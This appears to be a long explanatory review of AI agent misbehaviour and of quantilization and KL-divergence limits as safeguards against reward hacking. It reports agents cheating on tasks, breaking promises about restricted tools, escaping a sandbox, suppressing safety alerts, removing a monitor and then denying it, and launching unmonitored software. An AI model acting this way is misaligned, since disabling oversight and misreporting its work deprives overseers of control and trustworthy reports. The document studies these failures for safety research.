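| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

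The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. If each scenario has one variant, each model completed 125 runs, and a rate of 0.8% corresponds to one run. Chance could then easily explain the difference between 0.8% and 4.1%, but not the difference between either figure and 50.9%.

This is strong evidence that capable agents don't have to cheat often. It is weaker evidence that cheating has fallen over time, because Gray Swan compared current models from different companies, and the chess, cybersecurity and Gray Swan tests all used different tasks. Even at a rate of 0.8% per run, an agent that completed 1,000 similarly tempting tasks would cheat on about eight of them.

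### Training that favours the grader

A model with a low cheating rate may be doing what its developers intended, or it may have learned that its grader will reward honest work. The cheating rate alone doesn't show which, because the model behaves the same way in both cases until the grader rewards something else.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate them. Their team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, took two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles, papers and textbooks. One copy learned from these that graders reward a certain way of writing code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and computed

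grader gap = rate when the grader favours the style − rate when the grader opposes it.

Suppose the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%. The gap is 50 percentage points, so the model tends to follow the grader's preference. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the leadership's would have a negative gap. Opposing the two preferences matters because a model that learned only what graders like might treat it as what everyone likes.

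The team applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capability-focused training run that included no safety training. The grader gap generally grew from the early versions to the late ones. The gaps between other authorities, such as users and leadership, stayed flatter and close to zero. Training apparently made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, rather than to instructions in general.

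In the test most relevant to a stuck agent, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then was given a task it could not finish without that tool. Whether it broke the promise or admitted failure depended much more, in the late version, on whether it believed graders reward finishing at any cost or honesty about failing. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

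The researchers checked the method on models whose tendencies they knew. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards. On one coding style, this version's grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second model, which had learned reward hacking less thoroughly, showed a much smaller effect.

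These checks make the measure credible, but the main result covers only intermediate versions of one model from one training run. It also concerns a disposition, which Højmark and colleagues distinguish from cheating. A model can cheat out of a narrow habit without thinking about a grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as it expects good behaviour to score well.

The finding is consistent with the low rates in the Gray Swan test, which covered finished models after safety training, but it affects how far to trust those rates. If a model's honesty depends on signs that a grader will reward it, its rate on a test may not carry over to a blocked task where only the result seems to count. Nobody has shown that this explains the current leaders' scores. The study supports testing models during training as well as at the end, and rewarding honest reports of failure on impossible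 tasks.

### Two agents and their monitors

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases that show how much the new safeguards depend on agents not tampering with them. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) dates the cases to October 3 and October 6. In both cases, the agent was doing routine engineering work inside the company.

In the first case described in *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026), a researcher asked an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol to build test tasks from employee feedback on Slack, and told it not to post anything there while searching. The system monitoring the agent for misbehaviour then stalled. The agent concluded that the instruction did not cover automatic safety alerts. A second agent working under it agreed and warned against silencing them. The first agent then reversed its decision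 and had the alerts suppressed. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no person received them. The first agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

In the second case, a user asked an agent based on GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a system from existing reference code. Another agent had already told the Astra agent never to disable the monitor. When the Astra agent delegated the work, it weakened this instruction to a requirement to monitor "as appropriate" to the reference code, and both it and the subagent read the new wording as permission to remove the monitor. The Astra agent reported the job as done without mentioning this, and when the user asked directly, it denied having removed the monitor.

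ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that OpenAI suggested the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but acknowledged that it had no satisfying explanation. Over-persistence fits the Sol agent's case better than the Astra agent's, because the Sol agent faced an obstacle when the monitor stalled in the middle of its work. Nothing in the account suggests that the Astra agent was stuck, and persistence alone does not explain a false denial.

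OpenAI has since specifically instructed its automatic reviewer to detect and block attempts to disable monitoring. According to Zorz, the company had also seen several cases in which a monitored agent launched new software that was not monitored. OpenAI plans to require a documented safety argument for the monitoring of each type of workload, and to automatically shut down any workload that falls short. Trajectory-level monitoring has to cover both the agent and anything it starts, and the agent should not be able to change the monitoring.

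### What incidents and experiments can each show

An incident report can prove that a behavior is possible under real working conditions. In the speedrun case, a model spent an hour breaking out of a sandbox to finish a minor part of a task. Few people would have thought to test for that. Incident reports also show which safeguards failed and in what order.

Lists of incidents are poor evidence of how often agents misbehave. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes an earlier monitoring system that reviewed tens of millions of interactions at OpenAI. In 10 million interactions, behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 would produce 100 cases. A longer list may therefore reflect more use or better monitoring as easily as worse behaviour.

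Public lists also contain only what someone noticed and chose to disclose. After the press reported another incident that OpenAI had not disclosed separately, the company said that developers have no clear standard for reporting misalignment, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public catalogue, scores each case for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it concealed. It counts 25 cases with elements of both, and none in which an agent took effective steps to disable monitors or erase the evidence. The absence of such cases is less reassuring after the October cases, and an agent that hid its actions completely would not appear in the catalogue.

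Incident reports are least useful for identifying causes. The long-running model differed from earlier ones in ability, training and length of work, so it is impossible to tell from its behaviour which of these mattered. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause by changing one factor at a time. The steering study changed one internal pattern and kept the tasks the same, and Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about graders. In the chess experiment, adding one hint changed how GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet behaved.

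The experiments are less realistic than the incidents. Their tasks are short and often impossible by design, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in one. The experiments make it plausible that failure and training pressure make models more likely to cheat, and the incidents show that agents at work overstep their limits when something blocks them. It is still an inference that the same pressures caused the incidents, because nobody has run the experiments on the agents involved.

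### Forgotten, misread or overridden instructions

The mildest explanation for the incidents is that the agents lost track of what people had told them. An instruction given at the start of a run may be many hours and thousands of actions old when it becomes relevant. OpenAI reported some evidence for this explanation. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training this skill kept the model aligned for longer. But OpenAI changed several other things at the same time and published no separate figures for this training, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from it.

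Forgetting cannot explain everything the long-running model did. thezvi finds it hard to believe that the model forgot it was not supposed to escape, and argues that its goal overrode its instructions. The scanner case supports this view most clearly, because the block had just reminded the model of the limit, and the model described its next step as a way around it. In the speedrun, forgetting the order to use only Slack might explain why the model wanted to publish on GitHub, but not why it spent an hour breaking through the barrier that stopped it.

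Misreading is a more plausible explanation for part of the October cases. The Sol agent had been told not to send messages, which a literal reader could take to include alerts. The Astra agent's rule lost its force when the agent reworded it for another agent. However, the Sol agent had interpreted its instruction correctly before changing its interpretation, and the Astra agent had received an explicit prohibition. An agent that understands a limit and then adopts a reading that happens to remove the obstacle is closer to rationalising than to misreading.

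An operator can test these explanations by trying the remedy for each. If the agent forgets the instruction, repeating it just before the critical step should stop the behaviour. If the agent misreads the instruction, more explicit wording should stop it. If the agent continues after both, the goal is probably outweighing the instruction, and only different training or a barrier outside the agent's control will help.

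Zorz reports that OpenAI plans tests of this kind for the October cases. It will build paired evaluations, which could compare, for example, how often an agent removes a safety monitor with how often it removes an equally inconvenient component unrelated to safety. It will also restart agents many times from the same point to see how their behaviour varies, and examine their internal activations. If agents remove both components equally often, they probably do not understand why monitoring matters. Removing the monitor more often would be evidence of a tendency to evade oversight.

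## Quantilization: sampling from the best of trusted behaviour

Quantilization prevents a system from taking any action much more often than a trusted reference policy would, whereas monitoring catches a bad action after the system has chosen it. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, proposed it in 2015. She wanted an alternative to maximizers, which always take the highest-scoring action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, gives the example of a maximizer that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether its trades cause a crash.

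### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer needs a reference policy, a proxy reward and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It chooses an action in three steps:

1. Rank the reference policy's actions from the highest proxy reward to the lowest.
2. Go down the ranking, adding up the actions' probabilities under the reference policy, until the total reaches q. If the last action would push the total past q, count only the part that fits.
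3. Pick one of these actions at random, in proportion to the probabilities counted.

Actions in the top fraction q become 1/q times as likely as they are under the reference policy, and all others get a probability of zero. When q is 1, the quantilizer is the reference policy. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer that can choose only among actions the reference policy sometimes takes.

Suppose that for the coding agent described earlier, rewriting a test scores highest, editing the program second and reading last. The row for q = 1 below shows the agent's reference policy.

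| q | Rewrite a test | Edit program | Read documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At q = 0.1, the quantilizer cheats every time, just as a maximizer would, because the reference policy already cheats a tenth of the time. If the reference policy rewrote a test only once in 10,000 choices, the quantilizer would do so at most once in 1,000.

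With a language model, an operator can approximate a quantilizer by sampling. To get q = 0.01, the operator draws 1,000 answers, scores them and returns one of the ten best, chosen at random.

### The bound and its proof

Write π_ref(a) for the reference policy's probability of action a, Q(a) for the quantilizer's, and c(a) for any cost that is never negative. By construction, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely:

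Q(a) ≤ π_ref(a)/q.

Multiplying both sides by c(a) preserves the inequality because c(a) is not negative. Adding up over all actions then gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ π_ref(a) c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the reference policy's. The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 10 times the reference policy's when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times when q = 0.01. The procedure never uses c, so the bound also covers harms nobody has thought of. If c is 1 for a disaster and 0 for everything else, the bound limits the probability of the disaster.

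Taylor also proved that a quantilizer has the highest expected proxy reward of any strategy that keeps the expected cost within 1/q times the reference policy's for every possible non-negative cost. If a strategy made some action more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy, a cost that fell only on that action would break the limit. Every acceptable strategy must therefore respect this cap on each action, and it gets the most reward by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows, working down the ranking until none is left. The cap is stricter than an equal KL budget, which limits only an average.

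Best-of-N sampling also has a cap, since it can make an action at most N times as likely as it is under the reference policy. But under the same cap, it chooses lower-ranked actions on average than a quantilizer does. The average choice of best-of-10 ranks at the 91st percentile of the reference policy's actions, compared with the 95th for a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

The optimality result assumes that the operator knows nothing about the cost except that it is never negative. An operator who knows more may do better with another strategy. For example, one who knows that the very highest scores usually come from cheating could sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles. Without that knowledge, excluding the top 1% lowers the expected score and slightly weakens the bound, from a factor of 10 to 11.1.

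### Lowering q after each stall

A smaller q allows stronger selection, so an operator whose quantilizer has stalled will be tempted to lower it. Suppose the reference policy causes a disaster once in a million choices, and the operator starts at q = 0.1 and halves q each time the quantilizer stalls.

| Stalls so far | q | Highest possible chance of disaster per choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
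| 1 | 0.05 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 5 | 0.0031 | 1 in 3,125 |
| 10 | 0.000098 | 1 in 98 |

Ten halvings raise the ceiling to about 1%, and seven more would raise it to 100%. Even if the system makes only one choice at each level, the ceilings for the first eleven choices add up to about 2%.

These are upper bounds, and the actual probability may be lower. Lowering q makes a low-scoring disaster less likely because the disaster drops out of the top fraction. But a disaster with the highest score of all has a probability exactly equal to the bound. Reward hacks tend to score very well, so their probability is probably close to the bound.

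*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a formula that helps choose q. The paper treats the true reward as the proxy reward plus a hidden part that is never positive and averages at least −k under the reference policy. The quantilizer's expected true reward is then at least its expected proxy reward minus k/q.

Suppose the reference policy's proxy rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and k is 1. The guaranteed true reward is

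100 − 50q − 1/q.

This is 49 at q = 1, 85 at q = 0.1 and −0.5 at q = 0.01. It peaks at about 86 when q is 0.14. Below that, each further cut in q adds more possible hidden loss than proxy reward. An operator with a rough estimate of k can calculate this value of q before the run starts and refuse to go below it, however long the stall lasts.

### Many small choices

The bound applies to a single choice. If a system quantilizes each of n steps separately, each step can make an action 1/q times as likely, so a sequence of n steps can become (1/q)^n times as likely. For 20 steps at q = 0.1, the factor is 10^20.

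Quantilizing each step separately can remove the protection completely. Suppose a disaster requires 20 particular steps in a row, and the reference policy takes each of them with probability 0.1. It completes the sequence once in 10^20 attempts, which in practice means never. But if each of those steps has the highest score at the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is certain to take all 20.

The problem is smaller when the steps are separate tasks and the total harm is the sum of the harm from each. The total expected harm is then at most 1/q times the reference policy's. An agent's steps usually aren't separate, because each one changes the situation the next one starts from.

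The alternative is to treat a whole plan as one action. The system samples complete 20-step plans from the reference policy, scores each plan and picks one at random from the best tenth. No plan becomes more than 10 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, but selection is much weaker. The table assumes that each step earns a score spread evenly between 0 and 1, independently of the others.

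| Method | Largest factor for a whole plan | Average total score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1 | 10 |
| Each step at q = 0.89 | 10 | 11.1 |
| Whole plans at q = 0.1 | 10 | 12.3 |
| Each step at q = 0.1 | 10^20 | 19 |

The second row spreads the same total factor of 10 over the 20 steps, so each step can discard only its worst 11% of actions. Choosing among whole plans gains more under the same limit, but only a quarter as much as quantilizing each step at 0.1. It also requires scoring a plan before carrying it out, which is easy for code in a sandbox but hard for a plan that involves other people.

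*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that avoids repeated choices in a different way. In an environment where a few states show a false reward, the agent wanders at random until it has visited every state. It then picks one state at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, goes there and stays.

Suppose 1% of states are corrupt and rewards run from 0 to 1. The theorem then sets the threshold at 0.9 and requires that at least 10% of states reach it, so at most one in ten of those states is corrupt. An agent that picks one of them at random has at least a 90% chance of getting a true reward of at least 0.9, so its average true reward is at least 0.81. A maximizer could end up in a corrupt state and get nothing. However, the agent has to visit every state before it chooses, which is unacceptable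 if a single visit to some of them would do serious damage.

### When the reference policy has nothing better

A quantilizer stalls when no action in its top fraction q is good enough. Lowering q helps only if the reference policy sometimes takes a better action. The quantilizer multiplies an action's probability under the reference policy by at most 1/q, so an action that the reference policy never takes still has a probability of zero.

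Rare solutions are also hard for a quantilizer to reach. If the reference policy finds a solution with probability p, the quantilizer chooses it with probability at most p/q. For an even chance at a one-in-a-million solution, q has to fall to two in a million, which also raises the ceiling on a one-in-a-million disaster to 50%. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an essay on building quantilizers from language models, concludes that a quantilizer becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful. That is a fair description when the operator doesn't trust the score, but it is too strong as a general rule, because a score that reliably ranks disasters low allows a quantilizer to become more powerful without becoming more dangerous.

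The essay also argues that the method takes a lot of computing power. Picking from the best thousandth of actions takes at least 1,000 samples and provides about 10 bits of selection, while reaching about 20 bits takes a million samples. The essay predicts that training larger models for longer will be a better use of that computing power.

A theorem in Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, shows that this limit is not specific to quantilizers. It covers any method that samples from a reference policy and scores the results with an imperfect reward model. If the aim is one particular answer, which the reference policy gives with probability p, then in the worst case the method falls short of that answer's true reward by at least

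ε / (4√p),

where ε is the reward model's typical error on the reference policy's own answers. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an error of 0.02, the shortfall is at least 0.05 for an answer with probability 1 in 100, and at least 0.5 for one with probability 1 in 10,000. No clever selection rule can guarantee a better result.

In the same paper, best-of-N's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems first rose with N and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising. N sets both the number of samples and the strength of selection. A quantilizer sets these separately, so an operator can draw 100,000 samples instead of 1,000 and still choose from the top 1%. The extra samples locate the top 1% more precisely, but they do little to end a stall because the limit on selection stays the same.

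When a model reaches the limit of what it can do, new information or tools will usually help more than stricter selection. But they change the reference policy, so the bound is then relative to a new policy, which someone has to check before relying on it.

### Objections

Ordinary behaviour may carry large risks. If the reference policy causes a disaster 1% of the time, a quantilizer's chance of causing one is at most 10% at q = 0.1 and 100% at q = 0.01, where the bound is useless. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad expected results. Using them only where ordinary attempts do little harm, such as writing code in a closed environment, would reduce this risk but exclude many of the tasks that people most want powerful systems to do.

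Large hidden benefits can also cause problems by cancelling large hidden harms in the reference policy's average. Suppose the policy takes two actions equally often, with hidden effects of −1,000 and +1,000. The average is zero, so the policy looks harmless. If the harmful action has a slightly higher score, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 takes it every time and loses 1,000. Carey proves that when hidden effects are unlimited in both directions, any departure from the reference policy can lead to an unlimited loss, so only exact imitation gives a guarantee. When hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure optimization.

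The original bound still holds if the operator counts only the harms as costs. In the example, the reference policy's expected harm is 500, and the bound correctly allows up to 1,000. But the operator must now estimate those harms directly and cannot rely on good average results for reassurance.

A trustworthy reference policy is also hard to get, since nobody knows how to write down a distribution over safe actions. For a stalled training run or search, the obvious candidate is the starting model, because people have at least observed its behaviour. But they can learn little about rare events this way. If an operator tests a policy n times and sees no disaster, the true disaster rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The number of clean tests needed to keep the ceiling on the quantilizer's disaster rate at 1% is inversely proportional to q, rising from 3,000 at q =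 0.1 to 300,000 at q = 0.001.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers training a model on human writing and prompting it to describe how a good person would do the task. The model might instead write as someone who wrongly believes they are good. Prompting for an extremely capable person changes the reference policy before q has any effect. Lowering q also favours rarer and more capable characters, one of which could be a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant, well-meaning biologist.

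The bound still applies. If the model writes as a deceptive AI in one answer in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 returns such an answer at most once in 1,000 choices. But a deceptive answer would probably score well, so the real rate could be close to that limit. One reply to the essay argues that quantilizers only need to be safer than ordinary optimization, in cases where the training data is safe and the task needs little filtering. This is a reasonable defence of the original idea, but it helps less when an optimizer has stalled, because a stall often means light filtering has already failed.

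Another reply is to feed the system's outputs back into the model as training data, so that the work it ordinarily produces gradually improves. Each step would be small, but the factors multiply, as they do for separate steps in a plan. If a model learned to imitate the output of a quantilizer with q = 0.1 and became the next reference policy, six such rounds would allow a factor of a million relative to the original policy. The essay's author doubts that a gradual path would be safe, since it could lead continuously from an average human to a dangerous model.

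A system that aims only for good enough results might build a maximizer to get them. Quantilization handles this risk fairly well. If the reference policy hands its decisions to a maximizer once in a million choices, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so at most once in 100,000.

It is less clear how to build the method into training, which one participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, called an open problem. Sampling and ranking works without any training, but only while 1/q is small enough for drawing the samples to be practical.

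### Carey's experiments

Carey tested a trained version on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy reward that an optimizer could exploit.

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | What the optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right at each step | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | Average forward lean | Time upright plus distance travelled | Leaned forward and fell over |
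| Video Pinball | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

People provided the demonstrations by playing each task hundreds or thousands of times. Carey ranked whole episodes by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to imitate them. Ranking whole episodes avoids the worst of the problem with separate steps. The reference policy was an imitator trained on all the demonstrations, and Carey ran each method five times with different random seeds.

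The quantilizers earned more true reward than the optimizer on all three tasks, but only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation. Larger values of q brought no substantial improvement on Hopper, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong.

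The pattern is also the opposite of what the theory predicts. Pinball is the only one of the three tasks where the hidden part of the reward can never be positive, so the guarantee holds only there. Carey points out that the networks saw a limited sample of demonstrations and imitated it imperfectly. The amount of data may explain much of the result, since the best 1% of episodes is about 38 in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Pinball, which is very little for training a network. In Pinball, the proxy reward did not clearly rise as q fell, so the selection apparently had little effect on what the network learned.

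Quantilization probably worked in Hopper because people who leaned further forward also tended to do better at the task. Choosing the demonstrations with the most lean therefore selected better ones, while the optimizer leaned much further than any person had and fell. Quantilization should help in this situation, where the proxy tracks the goal within trusted behaviour but fails outside it.

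## Budgets for divergence from a reference policy

A quantilizer limits how much more likely any single action can become than it was under the reference policy. Developers who train language models usually limit the KL divergence from that policy instead, because it is an average that a training algorithm can estimate from ordinary samples. They can penalize divergence, cap it or set a target for it. These three methods behave differently when an optimizer stalls or suddenly finds a way to score much higher.

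### Penalties, caps and controllers

A KL penalty subtracts the divergence from the reward, so that training maximizes

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β is the price of one nat. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, which charges each token β times the logarithm of its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the reference. A token whose probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.4 costs 1.39β. The reference is most often the model as it was before reinforcement learning, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that it can also be an earlier checkpoint from the same training.

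Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy under this objective is

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(reward(a)/β).

Penalizing divergence from the reference policy can be read as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring reply, even if the reward is perfect. The penalty prevents this collapse partly because it contains an entropy bonus with coefficient β.

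Suppose that for the coding agent described earlier, rewriting a test earns 1, editing the program earns 0.5 and reading the documentation earns nothing.

| β | Rewrite a test | Edit program | Read documentation | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | below 0.001 | 2.03 |

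Under a penalty with a fixed coefficient β, the policy's final divergence depends on how large the rewards turn out to be, because multiplying every reward by four has the same effect as dividing β by four. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. Once their agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the fixed penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty strong enough to do so prevented the agent from learning at all.

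A hard cap maximizes the reward subject to KL ≤ Δ. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that the solution has the same form as above, with β set to the value that uses up the budget. If the rewards grow, β rises to match. Cohen's team switched to this kind of cap by designing a network that takes the budget as an input and cannot exceed it.

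A controller adjusts β during training to keep the divergence near a target. In Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 version, each update compares the measured KL with the target and changes β by at most 2%. Doubling β therefore takes about 35 updates, and a policy that finds an exploit can overshoot the target in the meantime. If a stalled policy's divergence is below the target, the controller automatically loosens the limit by lowering β until the divergence reaches the target.

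All three need a clear unit, because a limit of 0.05 nats per token allows 10 nats over a 200-token reply and 1,000 nats over a 20,000-token agent run.

### The overoptimization laws of 2022

The best-known attempt to find out how much divergence is too much is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The researchers let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judges, which allowed them to measure the true objective exactly. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels, then optimized language models against the proxies. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed one curve for best-of-N sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

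R_best-of-N = d(a − b·d)

R_RL = d(a − b·ln d).

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, a sets the early gain and b sets how quickly overoptimization reduces it. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), or a KL of a²/(4b²), and the gain is gone at four times that KL. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the score peaks at 4 nats and returns to its starting value at 16. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain is gone at about 7.4 times the peak KL.

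The best-of-N law, whose form was chosen using data up to N = 1,000, predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters also peaked at almost the same KL, which suggests that the right budget depends more on the proxy than on the size of the policy. But reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for a similar amount of optimization, so a budget measured with one method can't be used for the other.

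Mroueh later showed that part of the pattern is mathematically unavoidable. If the rewards of the reference policy have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, the average proxy reward can rise by at most √(2·KL) standard deviations, whatever the training algorithm. The limit is 2 standard deviations at 2 nats and 4 at 8 nats, so doubling the possible gain requires four times the budget.

A KL penalty seems to affect what the policy learns as well as when it stops, at least in one setting. In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like early stopping, since it halted the policy sooner but did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. They warned that this might depend on their settings. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained chat models of three sizes with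 and without a penalty and stopped every run early. The penalized models still won 4 to 9 percentage points more of their comparisons with reference answers.

### Best-of-N on the same scale

The KL divergence of best-of-N sampling has a simple formula. Rank the reference policy's answers from 0 to 1 by score. The reference policy draws ranks evenly, while the best of N draws has density N·u^(N−1) at rank u. The average logarithm of that density is

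ln N − (N−1)/N.

Going from N to 2N samples adds ln 2 − 1/(2N), which is always less than 0.7 nats.

| N | KL (nats) | Added by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.63 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 0.69 |

Best-of-N sampling takes about 60,000 samples to reach a divergence of 10 nats from the reference policy, and about 1.3 billion to reach 20. The number of samples required therefore limits how far best-of-N can go, whereas reinforcement learning has no such limit.

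Mroueh proves that the formula is exact when scores are continuous and an upper bound otherwise. The difference matters for pass/fail tests. If half of the reference policy's answers pass and ties break at random, best-of-N stays within ln 2 (0.69 nats) of the reference, however many samples it draws.

Best-of-N can select bad answers even when its KL divergence from the reference policy is small. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) study a softer version that picks among the N answers at random, favouring those with higher scores. They find that this reduces overoptimization, especially when the proxy is poor.

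### An average limit and a worst-case limit

Because KL divergence is an average, a policy can spend its whole budget on one kind of event. Suppose the reference policy causes some event with probability q and the new policy causes it with probability p. The cheapest way to make that change costs

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

If the reference policy gives an event a probability of one in a million, a KL divergence budget of 10 nats allows the optimized policy to raise that probability to about 76%. A worst-case limit like a quantilizer's, which caps every probability ratio, allows at most 2.2% when the cap is e^10 (about 22,000).

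| Budget | Highest probability under a KL cap | Highest probability under a ratio cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat (ratio 2.7) | 9.5% | 0.0003% |
| 2 nats (ratio 7.4) | 18% | 0.0007% |
| 5 nats (ratio 148) | 41% | 0.015% |
| 10 nats (ratio 22,026) | 76% | 2.2% |

Two policies with the same KL from the reference can therefore give a rare event very different probabilities. At 10 nats, best-of-N draws 60,000 samples and raises the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most 5.8%. Reinforcement learning could raise it to 76% at the same KL.

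A limit on average divergence is still useful when the danger comes from many small changes, such as a gradual slide into flattery or padding, but it protects poorly against a rare disaster that happens to score well. To guard against that, an operator needs the individual probability ratios between the policy and the reference, and a sample of the policy's outputs will reveal a large ratio only if it includes the rare event.

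### When errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL limit can fail even when the divergence is close to zero. This failure requires a heavy-tailed reward, one whose probability of extreme values falls off more slowly than any exponential curve.

Suppose that under the reference policy, the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², for any t above 1, so its average is 2. Rewards above 1,000 occur one time in a million. A policy that raises their frequency to 1% and otherwise behaves as before has an average reward of about 22 and a KL of 0.08 nats. A policy that instead raises the frequency of rewards above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 also averages about 22, but its KL is only 0.00015 nats. If rewards followed a bell curve, a KL budget that small would allow the average to rise by less than 0.02 standard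 deviations.

If errors in the score produce extreme rewards, the true value barely changes. Penalizing divergence does not help, because exploiting the errors incurs almost no penalty at any β. By contrast, when errors have light tails and are independent of the true value, and that value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without bound.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them, so it is unclear how often the bad case occurs. Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models and found rewards that looked light-tailed. When they searched for strange text that one of the models would overrate, the best they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring about those two models, but errors in a real reward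 model are probably not independent of quality.

A bounded reward, such as a pass-or-fail test, rules out this failure because it cannot have a heavy tail. Trading profits and measured program speedups can have one, and a single timing bug may add more to a measured speedup than all the real improvements combined. Clipping such scores at a plausible maximum does little harm, but it does not prevent a cheat that earns full marks on an ordinary test.

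### Imitators in unfamiliar situations

In practice the reference policy is usually a model trained to imitate trusted people, not their actual behaviour. This matters because KL divergence is asymmetric. Training keeps KL(trusted ‖ imitator) small, so the imitator gives reasonable probability to whatever the trusted people do, but this does not ensure that it avoids what they would never do. If the people never press a certain button and the imitator presses it 1% of the time, then for an agent that copies the imitator exactly, KL(agent ‖ imitator) is zero but KL(agent ‖ trusted) is infinite.

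Cohen and colleagues prove that this gap becomes serious in situations that have never occurred. Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of what it has seen and halves an explanation's initial weight for each extra bit in the program needed to express it.

Any program that predicts the trusted people well can be altered by adding a clause that makes it choose actions earning close to the maximum reward once event E has happened. If the clause takes 30 bits, the altered program keeps at least 2^−30 of the original's weight until E happens, because the two programs make identical predictions until then and no amount of data can separate them. When E happens, the imitator must therefore give the reward-maximizing behaviour at least that much probability. An agent that switches to this behaviour completely has a KL of at most 30 ln 2, or about 21 nats,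 from the imitator, however long it continues.

More training data hardly helps. It can only rule out events that have already happened, and the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. To prevent the switch, the budget would have to stay tight almost forever.

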